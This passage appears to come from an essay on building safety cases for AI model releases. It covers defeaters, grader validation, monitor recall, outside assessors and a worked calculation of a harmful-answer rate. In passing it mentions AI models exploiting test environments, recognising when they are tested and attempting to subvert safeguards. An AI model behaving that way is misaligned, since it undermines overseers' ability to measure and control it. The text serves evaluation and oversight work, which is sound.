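A confidence argument can easily turn into a list of favourable facts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, therefore calls for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument behind it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. Rebutting defeaters are reasons to believe a claim is false, while undercutting defeaters are reasons to doubt it without showing that it is false. If someone read all 10,000 answers and found 120 harmful ones, that would rebut the developer's claim. If the harness turned out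 to have cut long answers short, the claim might still be true, but the 0.64% would no longer support it.

Published research is a good source of undercutting defeaters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues concluded that language models are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and found that different judges disagreed about the same material. If a tenth of the developer's requests are about money, a reviewer can reasonably ask how many of the harmful answers to those requests the grader caught. Alloula and colleagues found that judges seldom adjust to an unfamiliar definition of safety, which raises a separate doubt about whether the grader is following the rubric at all.

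*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes how Assurance 2.0 handles such doubts. The case's author first builds the positive argument, then looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. Somebody must explicitly accept any that remain before the case is complete. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds that building counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion, can reduce confirmation bias. In our example, a colleague of the developer would argue as strongly as possible that more than 1% of the answers are harmful, perhaps starting with the fictional stories in which the grader tends to miss harm.

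Some engineers express progress as a "Baconian probability", written *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters and *x* the number resolved. A team that has resolved 10 of 12 would report 10|12. The notation is a useful record, but it does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. If the team listed and resolved another eight, all trivial, it could report 18|20 with the same two serious defeaters still open.

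### What AI safety cases require of their tools

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is an early template for supporting the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. It came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. The template breaks the claim into risk models, such as a non-expert using the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. It then replaces each risk with tasks that an evaluator can run. For example, "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails this set of vulnerability tasks". The template also states, as a side-claim, the assumption that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

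The template also requires evidence that the evaluation followed best practice. For a grader, though, that is a loose standard, because official guidance sets no acceptable error rate. Two developers could follow the same guide, and one could end up with a grader that misses 5% of harmful answers while the other's misses 25%.

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative thresholds for frontier AI, and tying test scores to one would suggest rigour that does not exist. This objection would be strong if the developer turned the 1% into a yearly probability of injury. It is weaker against a claim about the share of harmful answers, which people can check by reading and counting. Deciding that 1% is low enough for release is still a qualitative judgement.

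*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) focuses its safety argument on the grader. In the paper's demonstration, one agent plays an anaesthetist and summarises a patient's risks before surgery, while others play specialists and write their own summaries. A language-model judge scores the agreement between the anaesthetist and each specialist out of 100. The share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also listed counts for 30% of the score, and a short list of critical safety rules for another 30%. Correctness, the order of priorities and the recommended actions make up the rest.

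A weighted score like this can hide a dangerous omission. If the anaesthetist agent misses one critical item, the judge can give it at most 0.4 for that part, but full marks elsewhere would still bring the total to 82, a "medium" grade. The design therefore caps the total at 69 after a major miss and calls for human review. The cap works only if one of the agents notices the problem. Suppose the patient once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can make high levels of oxygen dangerous even years later. If both agents overlook this in the record, they will agree, and the score can be close to 100.

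Clegg and colleagues also found that the model explained its coverage score as matched items divided by total items, although the prompt it had derived for the judge did not state that formula. The prompt also included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies but did not specify the size of the penalty. Clegg and colleagues conclude that a model's explanation of its own scoring is not sufficient evidence for a safety claim, and ask for explicit definitions, traceable evidence and proof that the calculations are deterministic.

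The developer can meet this standard for the arithmetic, since the grader returns only a label and ordinary code counts the labels. The label itself depends on the grading model's judgement, which nobody can trace in the same way, so the practical substitute is to measure the grader's error rate. This is easier for a classification task like the developer's than for a summary, where a checker has to look for things that are missing. Clegg and colleagues report no error rates for their own demonstration, because these would depend on the model, so their paper shows how such a judge could fail but not how often it would.

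OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 treat graders mainly as part of training. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI wants to tune graders so that models lose reward for exploiting a test environment. It also proposes write-once storage for agents' transcripts, blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests, and live monitoring with high recall.

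To establish that a monitor has high recall, a team needs labelled cases of misbehaviour, including ones the monitor missed. Storing transcripts in write-once storage would help a reviewer confirm that nobody had edited them. Tuning a grader doesn't by itself show that the grader is accurate, so the team still has to measure how often it is wrong after tuning.

The guidelines also include something close to a search for defeaters. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member must look for holes in the safety case, assess the risk independently, and write a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Each senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the argument, and if a new problem might invalidate it, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected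 training.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks this is a good list to aspire to, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and is uneasy about relying on lists of risks. Any search for defeaters has the same weakness, because a team can resolve every doubt on its list and still have missed the important one.

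Outside assessors may raise doubts that the team missed. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine alignment and safeguards. OpenAI describes this work as complementing its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors can receive source code, evaluation data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will test claims including one that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore see Apollo's conclusion about a monitor without the supporting data, although Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

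### Disclosure in system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Cards for successive models are hard to compare if the tests change between them. OpenAI therefore added results from its full set of monitorability tests to its existing cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. These tests measure how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The o3 card also includes results for the older o1 on the tests that don't involve tools.

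OpenAI has released datasets and reference code for this work too, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. Outsiders can use the code to look for faults in the harness and repeat the calculations. To judge a grader, they also need its exact version, its rubric and its error rates against human labels. If a team doesn't release the error rates, outsiders have to produce their own labels.

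A card also needs to include any changes since the previous card and, if the grader is new, the result of a bridging study. All of this would fit on half a page.

### The developer's argument, assembled

The claim is that fewer than 1% of the released chat model's answers to the defined set of requests are harmful under the written rubric. The confidence argument has one sub-claim for each tool. Suppose a colleague mixed 60 known harmful answers into the readers' batches, and the readers recognised 57 of them. Suppose also that the developer reran the 40 requests that had crashed and got answers to 38.

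| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness: each transcript contains the answer that the released product would give | Prepared answers arrived whole, the log accounts for all 10,000 requests, and the team found every planted fault | The public may get a slightly different copy of the model | A change to the product's instructions, filters or serving that nobody has tested |
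| Grader and readers: together they give a sound estimate of the number of harmful answers | Readers confirmed 51 of 150 flags, found 4 harmful answers among 3,000 unflagged ones and recognised 57 of 60 planted ones | Grader and readers may overlook the same rare kind of harm | A fresh sample with many more missed harmful answers |
| Analysis code: the estimate and interval follow from the labels | A second program gave the same result, and the code recovered known rates from simulated data | Two requests crash every time | A correction that raises the upper end of the interval to 1% or more |

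The table doesn't show whether the 10,000 requests resemble what the public will ask, or whether 1% is low enough. These questions are part of the safety argument and can't be settled by checking the tools.

Before release, the developer should write down the grounds for withdrawing the claim, because once the model has customers, the company will have a motive to explain a problem away. Withdrawing the claim would mean that the evidence no longer supports the release, not that the model is unsafe. The company would then have to restrict the product, take it offline or test it again.

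### Combining the uncertainties

The calculation starts from the estimate of 0.64% and the two errors that come from chance. The 10,000 requests are a random draw, and another draw might have produced more answers like the 51 that readers confirmed. This could raise the rate by about 0.16 percentage points. The 4 harmful answers among the 3,000 unflagged ones are also a small number, and the true share of misses could be high enough to add about 0.21 points. Errors from independent sources seldom reach their extremes together, so the developer combines them by adding their squares:

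upper end = 0.64 + √(0.16² + 0.21²) = 0.90%

If the developer had simply added the two errors, the upper end would have been 1.01% and the claim would have failed. The calculation therefore belongs in the analysis plan, where a reviewer can check whether the errors are independent.

The readers recognised 95% of the planted answers, so they probably missed about one in 20 of the real ones. To correct for this, we divide 0.90% by 0.95, which gives 0.95%. Only 60 answers were planted, so we also allow for chance in the readers' success rate, which raises the figure to 0.97%. Counting both crashed requests as harmful adds 0.02 percentage points, for an upper end of 0.99%.

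The claim still holds, but the upper end is only about one harmful answer per 10,000 below 1%. The calculation also doesn't account for the harness, which may make the tested copy of the model behave differently from the public copy. If the public copy gave two more harmful answers per 10,000 than the tested copy, the upper end would pass 1%. The developer can't estimate this effect from the existing transcripts, so the safety case should state this uncertainty next to the 0.99%.

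The upper end of the 95% interval should decide whether the model passes, even though the best estimate is still comfortably below 1%. If a model's true rate were exactly 1%, a rule based on the best estimate would pass it about half the time, while a rule based on the upper end of the interval would pass it about one time in 40. Since the developer bears the burden of proof, the uncertainty should count against the claim. The rule also encourages careful measurement, because a larger sample makes the interval narrower.

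A reviewer could also calculate a single probability that the whole argument is sound. Suppose the claim needs all three sub-claims, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%, or about 14% if the sub-claims are independent, since 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857. To be 95% confident overall without assuming independence, the reviewer would need more than 98% confidence in each sub-claim.

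This calculation shows how quickly modest doubts accumulate, but its inputs are mostly opinions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that outsiders can hardly rely on a developer's probabilities that they can't reproduce. It proposes a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates, in which language models play the experts. That makes the procedure easier to repeat, but nine similar models may provide only about as much information as two independent opinions.

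Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can express how much confidence a case provides. The developer should calculate what can be derived from counts, such as the 0.99%, and describe the other doubts in words, with the reasons for accepting them.

### When full validation costs too much

A practical objection is that developers don't have time for this much validation. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor a month later. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take six people four months. A developer that validated every tool that thoroughly for every model would always be reporting on a model it had already replaced, while less careful competitors moved ahead.

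Some tools take much more work to validate than others. Tests of the harness and analysis code run automatically once somebody has written them. In the example, two people who each read all 3,150 answers, at a minute per answer, would need about 105 hours in total. That is little for a company that trains language models, but the same work for 20 languages would take about 2,100 hours, and transcripts of agents can take far longer than a minute to read.

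Developers also have some choice over how fast they release models. OpenAI says its new requirements, including safety cases, slow its releases but give it greater confidence. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. A smaller company with one product might find a delay harder to afford, but it has other options.

It could make a weaker claim to leave a wider margin for errors in its tools. To support a claim that fewer than 2% of answers are harmful, the readers could check the 150 flagged answers and only 600 unflagged ones, less than a quarter of the work. Even if 2 of the 600 were harmful, the upper end would be about 1.8% with the same allowances for missed harm and crashed runs. This helps only if the people who decide on release would accept a model with a harm rate of 2%, and they should settle that before they see the results.

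When the doubt concerns one kind of request, the developer may do better to narrow the claim. If the grader is unreliable on financial advice, the developer could make the product decline such requests and limit the claim to the rest. Hawkins and colleagues list this kind of restriction on use among their remedies. The developer would then have to check that the product does decline these requests, because users will still make them.

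People can also grade the cases that decide the result. In the developer's test, these are the 6,850 unflagged answers that nobody has read. If the readers read them all and found harm at the same rate as before, the upper end would fall from 0.99% to about 0.90%. It would then be ten harmful answers in 10,000 below the 1% threshold, instead of one. At the same speed, this would take two people about 230 hours between them. A developer who can't spare that time, and whose managers won't accept a weaker or narrower claim, can still publish the counts but should not present them as proof that the model meets the threshold.
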